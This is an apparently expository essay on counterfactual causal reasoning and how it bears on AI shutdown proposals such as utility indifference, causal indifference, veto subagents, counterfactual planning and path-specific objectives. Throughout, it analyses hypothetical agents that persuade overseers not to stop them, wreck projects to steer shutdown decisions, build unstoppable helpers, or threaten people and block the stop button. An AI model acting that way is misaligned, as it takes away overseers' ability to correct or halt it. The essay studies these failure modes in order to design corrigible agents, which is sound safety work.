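The last two rows follow by subtraction. If all 100 men took the drug, 49 would recover. All 49 are among the 70 who choose it, so none of the 30 who avoid it would recover with it. But 21 of those 30 recover without it, so the drug would harm 21 men. If no man took the drug, 21 would recover, all of them among the 30 who avoid it. None of the 70 would recover without the drug, so it helps the 49 who recover with it. The same steps show that it helps 28 women and harms none.

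These answers don't require assuming a coupling, but Mueller and Pearl chose the figures to give exact results. In each case, knowing what a patient would choose makes one of the two outcomes certain, which is the condition for a range to shrink to a single value. Dawid and Senn change the figures so that 20 of the 70 recover with the drug and 10 of the 30 without it. The drug then helps between 28 and 40 patients and harms between 0 and 12.

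Sometimes the extra data do not narrow the range. In the earlier example, the agent chose to persuade 50 overseers, and the persuasive message switched between 20 and 26 of them from stopping the agent to letting it run. Of the other 50, 15 let it run after the neutral message and 23 would have done so after the persuasive one, so the persuasive message would have switched between 8 and 23 of them. Adding the two groups gives 28 to 49, the same range that the trial gave alone.

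The method also assumes that the people in the trial resemble those outside it, and that a drug works the same way whether a patient chooses it or an experimenter assigns it. Dawid and Senn doubt that medical data often meet these conditions. They mention an arthritis study whose two parts had nearly identical protocols, but patients who took the same drug in different centres had different outcomes. The first condition, resemblance, is easier to meet for an AI system, because a company can randomise some messages and leave the rest to the agent within the same stream of conversations.

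### Whether to act on the answer

Dawid and Senn mainly reply that using even exact figures for help and harm would lead to worse decisions. A doctor who counts harm three times as heavily as help would not treat the men, because the 49 percent helped is less than three times the 21 percent harmed. Only 21 percent of the men would then recover, compared with 49 percent if treated. Treating whenever treatment raises the recovery rate maximises the number of recoveries, so a rule that uses the same information about the patient but decides differently can only reduce that number.

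The records of men's choices are still valuable, because a doctor can ask each man whether he would choose the drug. Men who would choose it never recover without it, and men who would decline it never recover with it. Following their wishes therefore gives 70 percent recovery, which the doctor can work out from forecasts alone. Sarvet and Stensrud show in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) that comparing two policies gives a lower limit on harm. Here 70 percent of men recover when they choose for themselves and 49 percent when everyone gets the drug, so treating everyone must harm at least 21 percent. Their *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) criticises Mueller and Pearl for using the extra data only in the counterfactual analysis. It argues that counterfactual and non-counterfactual analyses of the same data always agree on whether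 there is harm.

This still leaves the doctor who cannot ask the men what they would choose and who thinks it worse to harm a patient than to fail to help one. An ordinary utility, u(d, y), scores a decision d and the outcome y that follows. A counterfactual utility, ũ(d, y₀, y₁), also depends on what would have followed from the other decision. Someone with a counterfactual utility may find fewer recoveries acceptable, and Dawid and Senn's argument shows only that fewer patients would recover.

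Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, have an example in which such a preference looks absurd. A player must spin and fire one of two revolvers, each loaded with one bullet. One has six chambers and the other seven, so the chance of death is 1/6 with the first and 1/7 with the second. Anyone would choose the second. But suppose the six-chamber gun is the status quo, as in *The Application Matters* (2026), a later blog post about the example, and a "do no harm" rule counts a death caused by switching twice as heavily as a life saved by it. If the two outcomes are independent, the possibilities in every 42 games are:

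- The player survives with either gun in 30.
- Switching saves the player in 6.
- Switching kills the player in 5.
- The player dies with either gun in 1.

If each life saved counts as one half and each death caused as one, switching scores (3 − 5)/42 = −1/21, so the better choice under this rule is the gun that is more likely to kill.

Gelman and Mikhaeil conclude that anyone who wants an asymmetric utility should treat potential outcomes as random, not fixed. The utility then depends on the chance of survival with each gun, and switching is better because it raises that chance from 5/6 to 6/7.

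Their negative score also depends on how the outcomes with the two guns are coupled. If *k* is the probability that switching kills a player who would otherwise have lived, the probability that it saves one must be *k* + 1/42, and the score is 1/84 − *k*/2. If the outcomes are independent, *k* is 5/42 and the score is negative. If everyone who would die with the seven-chamber gun would also die with the six-chamber one, *k* is zero, the score is positive and the rule favours switching. Each gun's survival rate is the same under both assumptions.

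Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the preference is absurd only in that setting. They apply the same numbers to a judge who must either release a defendant or impose cash bail. If 5/6 of released defendants and 6/7 of those on bail avoid rearrest, and the outcomes are independent, bail prevents 6 rearrests in every 42 cases and causes 5. A judge might reasonably give more weight to the 5 it causes, because they result from the state's own action. Koch and colleagues also find the proposed repair ambiguous. With fixed outcomes coded 0 for death and 1 for survival, "switching saves the player" can be written as y₀ < y₁ or as (1 − y₀)y₁. These agree for zeros and ones, but when probabilities replace the outcomes, a score written the first way favours the safer gun, while one written the second way is −1/21 again.

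Koch and colleagues prove that counterfactual utilities meet the usual consistency conditions of decision theory if the decision-maker ranks whole sets of potential outcomes, not just the outcomes that happen. They also use such utilities to explain why most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. No ordinary utility for money fits both choices, but a utility that includes regret over the option not taken can. This fit is evidence that people have such preferences, but not that a decision rule should include them.

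None of this makes the preferences easier to satisfy. Koch and colleagues report an earlier proof that data can determine the expected value of a counterfactual utility in every population only if the utility is additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each involve one potential outcome. A utility that weighs help and harm equally is additive because it equals Y(1) − Y(0). Weighing harm three times as heavily makes it non-additive, because it then needs a term for patients who would recover only without treatment. With two options, every additive utility ranks policies in the same order as some ordinary utility, so caring about what would have happened under the other option can change the choice only if the utility depends on the coupling. With three or more options, an additive utility can change the choice without depending on the coupling.

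### Keeping counterfactuals but not invented causes

Beckers proposes a compromise between Pearl and Dawid. When a model gives only probabilities for an outcome, Pearl makes the model deterministic by adding an unobserved "response variable" that specifies the outcome under every setting. This variable sometimes stands for something real, such as an overseer's seniority. Beckers agrees with Dawid that it often doesn't, and that its properties then belong to the mathematics rather than the world.

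Beckers argues that this can happen even if the world is fundamentally deterministic. To illustrate his proof, suppose a game pays the number thrown on a die, but our model records only whether the throw was a six. If it was not, the payment is uncertain. Adding a variable for which of the five lower numbers came up would remove the uncertainty, but it would break Beckers's requirement that every combination of values describe a possible state of affairs, because a throw cannot be both a six and a three. We could have avoided this by recording the number thrown in the first place. Beckers answers this kind of objection by saying that nobody has a principled rule for choosing variables that always avoids the problem.

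His alternative starts from a model that lists all the real causes of each outcome, so that any remaining variation is due to chance. For the setting that actually occurred, the outcome is the one observed. Given the listed causes, outcomes under different settings are independent, so the observed outcome doesn't change the probabilities for any other setting.

The rule gives the sensible answer that calling tails would have won the lost coin toss. The way the coin landed is one of the causes of winning, and the call did not affect it, so the rule holds it fixed. A model that left out how the coin landed would give tails only an even chance of winning, but its list of causes would be incomplete.

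Dawid had suggested the same assumption himself. After rejecting determinism in the 2000 paper, he considered treating variables as "conditionally independent across complementary universes", given all the relevant background factors. He and Musio later returned to the idea, and Robins and Greenland also made this assumption. In 2024, Sainyam Galhotra and Joseph Halpern treated the values that an equation gives under different settings of the causes as independent, and Beckers proves that the resulting rule is equivalent to his own.

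Applied to the persuasion trial, the rule gives exact numbers if the message is the only cause of the overseer's decision and the rest is chance. The persuasive message then turns 0.49 × 0.79 = 0.387 of overseers from stopping the agent to letting it run, and 0.51 × 0.21 = 0.107 the other way. The difference is still 28 points. For an overseer who let the agent run after a persuasive message, the probability that they would have stopped it after a neutral one is 79 percent, whereas the trial alone put it between 57 and 100 percent.

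Overseers' decisions have other causes, and adding one to the model changes the answer. Suppose half of the overseers are lenient and let the agent run 78 percent of the time after the persuasive message and 42 percent after the neutral one. The other half are strict, with rates of 20 percent and zero. The averages are still 49 and 21 percent, but the share turned by the persuasive message is 0.78 × 0.58 = 0.452 among the lenient and 0.20 among the strict, or 32.6 percent overall. The figure of 38.7 percent was too high because overseers who were more receptive to one message were also more receptive to the other.

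Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, show that if the list of causes may be incomplete and nothing more is known about the missing ones, chance-based models allow exactly the same couplings as deterministic ones. The range for the overseers is then again 28 to 49 percent. The range narrows if we assume that no hidden cause makes an outcome nearly certain. For example, if every overseer has between a 10 and a 90 percent chance of letting the agent run after either message, the range is about 34 to 43 percent. Data can refute such an assumption but cannot confirm it. The trial would rule out a minimum chance above 21 percent, because that is the average after the neutral message, but it could not rule out that a few overseers never let the agent run.

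### Discovery or convention

Beckers justifies independence by arguing that any other coupling implies a connection that has no basis in reality once every cause has been listed. But someone can prefer the aligned coupling without believing in an extra cause. They may think we should imagine the same luck when we ask what would have happened under another message. No evidence could show that they are mistaken, because the two views do not differ on any observable outcome. Beckers calls the independence assumption an "artificial artefact of our representation", which serves to make the unrealised outcomes irrelevant.

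The compromise is therefore part fact and part convention. Whether a list of causes is complete is a factual question, though a hard one, and Beckers expects to answer it mainly for systems that people have built, such as computer programs. Independence settles by stipulation how chance would have turned out under a setting that never occurred, which is not a further fact that a longer list of causes would reveal.

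Once we accept the stipulation, though, the counterfactual no longer goes beyond a hypothetical. The 79 percent probability that an overseer would have stopped the agent after a neutral message is just the rate at which overseers with the same listed traits do stop it after such a message, regardless of what this overseer did after the persuasive one. A trial can estimate that rate, and Dawid could accept the number as describing only the next overseer of the same kind. Anyone who relies on it has to state the convention, because with no other causes listed, the aligned coupling would put the share of overseers turned by the message at 28 percent instead of 38.7 on the same data.

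## Indifference proposals compare averages, not individual cases

Utility indifference and causal indifference are the best-known proposals for agents that accept shutdown. Both are easy to explain with counterfactuals, such as the utility the agent would have received if nobody had pressed the button. But Dawid's objection doesn't apply to them, because their formulas contain only averages, which don't depend on the coupling (how outcomes with and without a press are paired in individual cases). Utility indifference does have a causal flaw, because it confuses observing an event with causing it, but designers can fix this without knowing how any individual case would have gone.

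### Compensation for shutdown

Carey and Everitt trace utility indifference to a 2010 technical report that Stuart Armstrong wrote for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The agent has one reward, R_N, for its normal task and another, R_S, for shutting down properly. If the overseer lets it continue, it receives R_N. If the overseer tells it to stop, it receives R_S plus a compensating payment:

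f = E[R_N | H=1] − E[R_S | H=0]

Both averages are for the first action the agent is considering. Suppose the task is worth 10 on average when the overseer lets the agent continue, and shutting down is worth 2. Then f is 8, and the agent expects 10 if it continues and 2 + 8 = 10 if it stops, so its expected reward is 10 whatever the chance of shutdown. Without f, a 30 percent chance of shutdown would reduce the expected reward to 7.6, and the agent would give up as much as 2.4 to keep the overseer from stopping it.

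The correction f has to change with the agent's prospects. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out indifferent between continuing and stopping, then wins the lottery. If its task is now worth 30, a correction of 8 leaves it 20 worse off when it stops, so it has a reason to resist. Recalculating f as 28 makes it indifferent again. In a realistic setting, the designers would need such a correction for every history of actions and observations.

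The compensatory reward does not weaken the agent's reason to obey, because it is the same whatever the agent does after the instruction. An agent told to stop therefore picks the action with the highest R_S, which is to shut down.

The last line of Carey and Everitt's algorithm for utility indifference gives the reward on shutdown as R_N + f, which appears to be a misprint for R_S + f. Soares and colleagues add f to the shutdown reward, and the terms cancel only if we do the same. With R_N + f, an agent could collect 10 + 8 = 18 by ignoring the stop instruction and finishing its task, so it would try to get the overseer to give that instruction. The corrected line also fits Carey and Everitt's description of the algorithm, in which the agent weighs R_N against R_S after the overseer tells it to stop.

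Soares and colleagues explain the first half of f as compensation for the utility the agent "would have achieved" if nobody had pressed the button. For a single conversation, this would be a cross-world quantity. Suppose half of all conversations are worth 20 if they continue and the other half are worth nothing. To compensate the agent exactly for a stopped conversation, we would have to know which kind it was. The formula instead gives the agent the same 8 for every stopped conversation, which is enough if the agent cares only about its expected reward.

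Each conversation gets one instruction and counts towards only one of the two averages, so changing the coupling changes neither. Two agents whose models agree on everything observable but disagree about every coupling would still calculate the same f and choose the same actions. "Counterfactual" in this proposal means something weaker than an intervention, because E[R_N | H=1] is just an average over the cases in which the overseer happens to let the agent continue.

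### Managing the news

The use of averages is also the source of the flaw. Soares and colleagues illustrate it with an agent whose task is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent can watch the coin, or it can build an arm that presses its shutdown button on tails. If it watches, the average of R_N when the button stays unpressed is 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the average is 10.

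The compensatory reward makes shutdown worth as much as continuing, so utility indifference scores every first action by E[R_N | H=1]. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the coin still lands tails half the time. It also has an equally bad incentive to change its overseers if they tend to shut it down after what it regards as very good news.

Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Causal decision theory instead rates an action by what it causes, and the arm causes only more shutdowns.

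The same thing can happen without a coin or an arm, because overseers tend to stop an agent when things look bad. Suppose an agent manages 100 projects. Fifty are going well and will be worth 16 each if finished, and the other fifty are going badly and will be worth 4 each if finished. Overseers let the agent continue with 40 of the good projects and 10 of the bad ones. The agent could wreck every bad project as soon as it sees trouble. A wrecked project is worth nothing, and overseers always stop it.

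| | Leaves bad projects alone | Wrecks bad projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good projects that overseers let continue | 40 | 40 |
| Bad projects that overseers let continue | 10 | 0 |
| Average R_N where overseers let the agent continue, E[R_N \| H=1] | 13.6 | 16 |
| Average R_N if the agent had to continue with all 100, E[R_N \| do(H=1)] | 10 | 8 |

Under utility indifference, the agent wrecks the bad projects because that raises its score from 13.6 to 16. Soares and colleagues warn of this behaviour. An agent that cannot reach its own button may commit itself to doing damage whenever things go worse than it expected, so that someone else will press the button. The last row shows that when the instruction is set from outside, wrecking the projects lowers the average from 10 to 8.

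The last two rows differ because how a project is going affects both the instruction and the reward. Doctors' choices distorted the survival figures in the earlier drug example in the same way. Researchers could measure every number in the table, the first three rows from logs and the last from an experiment, and none of the numbers depends on a coupling. Dawid's framework is designed for this kind of problem.

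### Setting the instruction instead

Replacing the conditional averages in f with interventional ones makes the payment E[R_N | do(H=1)] − E[R_S | do(H=0)]. This corrects the size of the payment, but the agent can still gain by choosing when to collect it. In the coin example, holding the button unpressed has no effect on the coin, so the first average is 5 with or without the arm. But an agent that has built the arm still gets the full 10 on heads. On tails, the arm presses the button, and the payment brings the agent's reward up to 5. Its average is therefore 7.5, more than the 5 it would get by watching.

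Causal indifference, which Carey and Everitt credit to Jessica Taylor (2016), goes further and takes the actual instruction out of the agent's planning. The agent chooses the policy with the highest value of

E[R_N | do(H=1)] + E[R_S | do(H=0)]

The agent plans for each instruction as if someone had set that instruction from outside, so nothing the agent does can affect which one it expects. If shutting down is always worth 2, the coin-watching agent scores 5 + 2 = 7 whether or not it builds the arm, so even a slight penalty for building it would be a reason not to. The agent with the projects scores 10 + 2 = 12 if it leaves the bad ones alone and 8 + 2 = 10 if it wrecks them.

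The second term also gives the agent a reason to remain stoppable. Suppose it could build a helper that ignores shutdown commands, which would raise R_N from 10 to 11 but reduce R_S from 2 to −50. Under utility indifference the agent builds the helper, since 11 is more than 10 and the payment covers any loss on the shutdown side. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain and however large the loss. Under causal indifference the helper reduces the score from 12 to −39, so the agent doesn't build it. (Neither method gives the agent a reason to keep its overseer properly informed.)

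Carey and Everitt use a simple shutdown reward that is zero if the system has shut down and −k if it is still running. The formula then becomes

E[R_N | do(H=1)] − k × P(S=1 | do(H=0))

The second chatbot, which keeps running in 40 percent of conversations when told to stop, would lose 0.4k. If k is large enough and an obedient policy exists, the agent does best by obeying.

To compare policies, a designer needs two distributions for each policy, one for each instruction, and adds their averages. This is already the kind of calculation Dawid recommends for the aspirin decision. Carey and Everitt's structural equations imply a coupling between outcomes under the two instructions, because they use the same noise terms for both, but the algorithm doesn't use the coupling.

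Adding the two rewards is essential. Suppose that R_N under do(H=1) is 0 or 20 with equal probability, and R_S under do(H=0) is 0 or 4 with equal probability. The averages are 10 and 2, and they add up to 12 under every coupling. A cautious designer might prefer to score each case by the lower of its two rewards. If high values go together, half the cases have rewards of 20 and 4 and the rest have 0 and 0, so the average score is 2. If high values go with low ones, every case includes a zero, so the average score is 0. No experiment could determine which average is right. Causal indifference avoids this problem because its score is additive, which is the condition Koch and colleagues gave for data to always determine a counterfactual utility.

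An agent can still get the interventional averages wrong, through the ordinary difficulties of causal inference. If it learned only from logs that did not record how the projects were going, it might estimate the value of continuing as 13.6 instead of 10. It could get the correct figure from an experiment that randomised the instruction, or from logs that let it average the good and bad projects separately.

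### Two subagents with a veto

Another design gives the two halves of the formula to separate subagents. One maximises the normal utility assuming do(H=1), and the other maximises the shutdown utility assuming do(H=0). Either can veto an action, in which case the agent takes a default action instead. An action can therefore go ahead only if each subagent calculates that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's.

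Suppose the default is worth 4 to the first subagent and 1 to the second. Both would accept an ordinary action worth 10 to the first and 2 to the second. The second subagent would veto the unstoppable helper, which is worth 11 to the first and −50 to the second. Each comparison involves a single intervention, so it passes the coupling test. The subagents could also bargain by maximising the product of their average gains, which for the ordinary action is (10 − 4) × (2 − 1) = 6. This requires no coupling, but multiplying the gains within each case and then averaging the products would.

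Both subagents also take into account what the agent has observed, and the timing matters. Observations made before the instruction only narrow down the kind of case. But suppose the overseer lets the second chatbot continue and it does. If the shutdown subagent then had to work out whether this same conversation would have stopped under do(H=0), it would face the question whose answer the trial only narrowed to between one third and one.

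The design avoids this by having the subagents agree in advance on who will take control. The first plans as if the instruction will certainly be to continue, so it expects to lose nothing by promising the second full control after a stop instruction. The second plans as if the instruction will certainly be to stop, so it promises the first full control after a continue instruction. When the instruction arrives, one of them takes over and the other's forecast no longer matters. As long as they agree before then, the counterfactuals they assume are only interventions.

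### Setting what people want

It is unclear how people would behave if someone set the button from outside. An overseer who wants to stop the agent but finds the signal still set to "continue" might press again or cut the power. *Stop button: towards a causal solution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes setting people's wishes instead. Let W be 1 if a human tries to press the button and 0 otherwise. Let B be 1 if someone presses the button and the agent shuts down, and 0 otherwise. Let V be the agent's ordinary utility.

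The post gives the agent the utility U = B_s + V_f. Here B_s is the value B would have if, counterfactually, a human tried to press the button, and V_f is the value V would have if no human did. The average of U is

P(B=1 | do(W=1)) + E[V | do(W=0)]

This is causal indifference, except that a different variable is set from outside. The instructions for calculating it confirm this. The AI runs its causal model of the world forwards and keeps resetting W to the chosen value. In training, the designers simulate a scenario both ways and adjust the agent to raise B in one version and V in the other. They never compare the two outcomes, so it doesn't matter whether the simulations use the same random numbers.

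In the post's example, on a Monday when nobody wants to stop the agent, B is low because the agent keeps running, but B_s is high because the agent would let people stop it. Before Monday, the claim about B_s is a hypothetical, which is all that training requires, and engineers could test it by having someone try the button. The same claim becomes a counterfactual after Monday, and for an unpredictable agent the data might then give only a range.

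A commenter raised a more serious objection. In the simulations, people's wishes never respond to what the agent does, but in reality they do. A capable agent might notice the difference once deployed, and what it learned in training might then no longer hold. The author replied that training would give the agent no incentive to frighten or manipulate people. The commenter answered that general abilities get used in ways that nothing directly selected for, as when humans invented condoms. The author's reply is correct about the formula, but the objection is about what a trained system would do outside its training conditions. Experimenters could investigate that by putting the trained agent in settings where people do react to it, and the question would be just as pressing if every coupling were known.

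### A planning world without a stop button

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes removing only the button's effect, leaving people's wishes and the button itself unchanged. The agent has two models. The "learning world" represents its real situation, in which it gathers observations. The agent uses these observations to build a "planning world", which it uses to choose its actions.

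In the learning world, pressing the button switches the agent from "go" to "stop", after which it does nothing. The agent also switches to "stop" after a set time, or if its expected score becomes suspiciously high. The planning world has no such switch, so the agent can keep acting after people press the button. The best plan there therefore includes no effort to guard the button to stay switched on. The real agent follows that plan until someone presses the real button, and then it stops.

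The agent may still have indirect reasons to interfere. Holtman's example is an agent that makes paperclips and plans to threaten people into helping. If its model predicts that threats work better once people can't reach the button, it may block the button first.

The agent's objective is the expected total reward in the planning world. It involves only one model and one distribution, so there is no second outcome to couple with the first. We could describe the planning world as an intervention that holds the switch at "go", which is all "counterfactual" means here.

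Holtman also distinguishes between a model that is a theory about a world and one that is a specification for something in it. Suppose a player throws two ones with a pair of dice and records a total of 12. This refutes a theory that the player adds up the dice. If adding them up was a rule of the game, the player has broken the rule but not refuted it. The missing switch is part of a specification. The designers know that the real agent will stop, and they leave the switch out to shape its plans. Dawid objects to untestable claims, and the designers make no claim by leaving out the switch. The planning world also contains a theory, because the agent has to learn how its surroundings respond to its actions, but the agent can check those predictions against what happens next.

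Holtman uses a cross-world quantity once, in an introductory example. A player throws a green die and a red die and adds them up. In a counterfactual version of the game, the red die has a six on every side. Holtman gives the probability that the counterfactual score is higher than the factual one as 5/6. This is correct if the green die shows the same number in both worlds, because the counterfactual score is then higher unless the ordinary red die shows a six. If the green die falls independently in each world, the probability is 20/27, or about 74 percent. In both cases, the average score is 7 in the factual game and 9.5 in the counterfactual one. The agent with the stop button compares plans by their averages, so its choice doesn't depend on which world would give the higher score in a particular game.

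### Obedience

Carey and Everitt's obedience condition, P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1, concerns one outcome under one intervention, so it passes the coupling test. Because it requires a probability of 1, it also determines the answer to a counterfactual question. If an agent always stops when told to, then in every past conversation where the overseer let it continue, it would have stopped if told to, since an outcome with probability 1 allows only one coupling.

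If engineers sent 1,000 randomly timed stop instructions and the agent obeyed them all, they could be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about 0.3 percent of the time. Further trials without a failure would lower that limit but could not show that the probability of obeying is exactly 1.

A low failure rate can still hide a serious problem. Suppose the agent fails to stop in one of every 1,000 conversations, and gains access to a spare server in one of every 1,000. The failures may be unrelated to the server, or they may all occur in the conversations where the agent has access to it. In both cases, the agent stops in 99.9 percent of conversations overall.

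To measure P(S=0 | do(H=0)) only for conversations in which the agent has gained access, engineers can wait until that happens and then send the stop instruction. They can do the same for any group of cases they can recognise before the overseer gives the instruction.

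## Proposals that need the same case under two settings

Dawid's objection applies to some proposals. Their formulas score an action, state a condition or set a penalty based on how the same conversation would go under two incompatible settings. Two designers could therefore agree about the result of every possible experiment and still build agents that behave differently.

### The instruction the overseer would have given

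Path-specific objectives aim to stop an agent from using some part of the world, such as a person's beliefs, as a means to an end. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call such a part "delicate". In one of their examples, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. A path-specific agent plans as if the person will stay there whatever the agent does, so it expects no gain from pushing them and takes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

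This version fixes the delicate state at a single value, but the general definition lets it vary from case to case. That definition scores an action by the reward the action would bring if the delicate state had the value it would have had in the same case under some default action.

Carey and Everitt describe causal indifference as a special case, in which the instruction H is the delicate state and the designers set it to each of its two values in turn. If we apply the general definition to the instruction, the agent's first action scores

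E[R(real, H(default))]

Here H(default) is the instruction the overseer would have given after the default action. R(real, h) is the reward when the agent takes the real action and someone sets the instruction to h.

Suppose that overseers say "continue" half the time after the default action. After the real action, an instruction to continue brings a reward of 1 half the time and nothing otherwise, and an instruction to stop always brings nothing. Experimenters could measure all of these rates. But the action scores a point only if two things are true of the same conversation: the overseer would have said "continue" after the default action, and the real action would have earned the reward if allowed to continue. How often both are true depends on the coupling:

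| Per 100 conversations | Aligned | Independent | Opposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default brings "continue", real action would earn 1 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Default brings "continue", real action would earn 0 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Default brings "stop", real action would earn 1 if continued | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Default brings "stop", real action would earn 0 if continued | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Expected score of the real action | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

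No experiment can show which column is correct, because the agent takes only one first action in each conversation. But the answer can affect what the agent does. Suppose the default action scores 0.3. Experimenters can measure that score directly, because the instruction and the reward both follow the same action in that case. The agent prefers the real action if the outcomes are aligned, and the default action if they are independent or opposed.

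However, the coupling does not affect the main safety claim. H(default) stays the same whatever the agent does, so the agent cannot raise its score by influencing the real instruction. Farquhar and colleagues prove this from the causal graph alone by cutting every path from the action to the delicate state. The coupling affects only which action the agent prefers once it has no reason to manipulate anyone. To predict that preference, or to check that training had produced the agent they specified, designers would need a number that they could not estimate from their data.

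### Independent noise terms

In practice, models of this kind often give a single number because they assume that the noise terms of different equations are independent. Farquhar et al. and Carey and Everitt both include this assumption in their model definitions. In the example, it means that whatever sways the overseer after the default action is unrelated to whatever determines the reward after the real action, so the score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

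Wang and colleagues give the general rule, known as the mediation formula. For each instruction, we multiply the average reward it brings after the real action by its probability after the default action, and add the results:

E[R | do(D1=real, H=1)] × P(H=1 | do(D1=default)) + E[R | do(D1=real, H=0)] × P(H=0 | do(D1=default)) = (0.5 × 0.5) + (0 × 0.5) = 0.25

Every term on the left is interventional. The cross-world part is the assumption that allows us to multiply them.

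That assumption can fail in ways the data cannot reveal. Suppose half of all users are patient. The default action is a plain answer, and patient users then continue while impatient ones stop. The real action is a joke. Every user is then equally likely to continue or stop, but only patient users bring the reward if the conversation continues. Patience affects only the instruction (continue or stop) after the plain answer and only the reward after the joke, so an experimenter who looked for a hidden common cause of the two would find none in either setting. Yet the users who would have continued after the plain answer are exactly the ones who bring the reward after the joke, so the score is 0.5, twice what the formula gives.

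*Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) calls a trait like patience a "cross-world confounder". Designers who recorded patience could apply the formula to each group separately and get 0.5, but they could never show that they had recorded every such trait. They also couldn't make the assumption true by randomising. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) points out that experimenters can neither enforce nor refute this kind of independence.

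The score of 0.25 is therefore the kind of answer Richardson and Robins object to. In their view, accepting such answers "severs the connection between experimentation and causal inference", a connection they consider central to the field's progress over the past century.

The assumption of independent noise terms is also much stronger than it looks. Wang and colleagues count the restrictions it imposes in a model with three yes-or-no variables, where the first affects the second and both affect the third. A first action, an instruction and an outcome could have this structure. The joint distribution of the potential responses takes 127 numbers to describe. If nothing unmeasured distorts the effect of the second variable on the third, 123 numbers remain free, and analysts can already work out the average effect. Assuming independent noise terms leaves only 19 free. Most of the 104 extra restrictions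 are cross-world, and a randomised trial could not test them.

Even so, independent noise terms do not determine how one variable's responses to two different settings are coupled, and some path-specific scores depend on that coupling. Suppose the agent's first action affects the user's mood, which is good half the time after either action. The user says "continue" when in a good mood and "stop" when in a bad one. The reward is 1 if the conversation continues and the user is in a good mood. Only the mood has a noise term, so that term has no others to depend on.

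The score now uses the mood twice. The mood after the default action determines the instruction, and the mood after the real action determines the reward. If the same users would be in a good mood either way, the score is 0.5. If the two actions please opposite halves of the users, it is 0. Farquhar and colleagues accept that experiments cannot identify the path-specific effects they define when those effects are spread over more than one time step. As in this example, the reason is that the action affects something that in turn affects both the delicate state and the reward.

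They suggest several ways to estimate the score. The most principled, in their view, is to forecast how the delicate state would develop under a trusted policy and then draw a value from that forecast. If the draw ignores the noise in the present case, it in effect replaces the original quantity with a different one. The score is then 0.25 in both the patience and mood examples, whatever the coupling, so it passes the coupling test. The agent still has no reason to influence the instruction, because its action does not affect the draw.

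Farquhar and colleagues tried three such estimates in a simulated recommender system, where the delicate state was users' tastes. All three reduced the drift in tastes by similar amounts, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The most careful estimate, which used random recommendations as the default, did only slightly better than one that held tastes at their starting values. Tastes drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. An agent can therefore change a delicate state without an incentive to, and knowing the coupling would not prevent that.

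### Vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt's definitions also contain many potential responses, so they might seem to have the same weakness. Their version of corrigibility, "shutdown instructability", requires obedience, caution and vigilance. The definitions of caution and vigilance both use U_{S=0}, the value the outcome would have had if the system had shut down.

An agent is cautious if E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. This condition is meant to stop an agent from making itself indispensable, for example by taking over a hospital's records so that switching the agent off would harm patients. Despite the notation, the formula contains a single average under a single intervention, E[U | do(S=0)], so the coupling cannot affect it.

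Vigilance concerns the overseer. A vigilant overseer asks for shutdown whenever, given what the overseer knows,

E[U | overseer's information] < E[U_{S=0} | overseer's information]

Suppose overseers sometimes see a warning. In conversations with the warning, letting the agent run is worth 2 half the time and −12 half the time, while shutting it down is worth 4 half the time and −4 half the time. The averages are −5 and 0, so a vigilant overseer who sees the warning stops the agent. That decision doesn't depend on which values occur together in the same conversation.

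The overseer's information does not create a problem either, because a shutdown cannot change information the overseer already has. The average on the right is therefore the average of U under do(S=0) among conversations with the warning, and experimenters could estimate it by forcing shutdown in some of those conversations.

Even if every coupling were known, both conditions would have another difficulty, because they depend on U, the outcome's real value to the user. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers with access to U could simply build an agent to maximise it, and would have much less need for instructions.

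### If people changed their minds

Non-obstruction, a property that Carey and Everitt take from Alexander Turner, also passes the coupling test, though it sounds even more counterfactual. The idea is that the agent would still serve people well if they wanted something else. Carey and Everitt formalize this by replacing the user's utility function with a new one, and the overseer's way of giving instructions with one that suits the new utility function. The agent is non-obstructive if the average outcome is still no worse than under shutdown. This passes the test because, for each replacement, it compares two averages.

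Even an obedient agent could do harm if its new overseer paid no attention. Carey and Everitt therefore consider only "vigilance-preserving" replacements of the overseer. Their Definition 13 requires that every draw of the noise terms that produces a vigilant overseer before the replacement also produces one after it. The definition is cross-world in form because it compares the same draw under two settings.

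Whether it is cross-world in substance depends on what the replacement can change. Whether an overseer is vigilant in a given conversation depends on what the overseer knows and which instruction the overseer gives. Everything the overseer knows comes before H. Carey and Everitt prove that replacing the utility function does not change H or its causes. Replacing the rule for H cannot affect anything before H. The overseer therefore knows the same things under both settings, and only the instruction can differ.

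In Carey and Everitt's general definition, a replacement rule is a fixed function of other variables in the model, with no noise of its own. We can therefore work out what the new rule would have output from the actual conversation alone, without a coupling. For example, if the new rule is to stop whenever a warning appears, we only have to check whether one appeared.

The coupling does matter if the new rule is unreliable. Suppose a warning calls for shutdown, and the present overseer responds to it 90 percent of the time and a replacement 95 percent of the time. No experiment could tell whether the replacement responds in every case where the present overseer would, or whether their lapses are unrelated. The change preserves vigilance in the first situation but not in the second, where the present overseer would ask for shutdown and the replacement would not in 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5 percent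 of cases.

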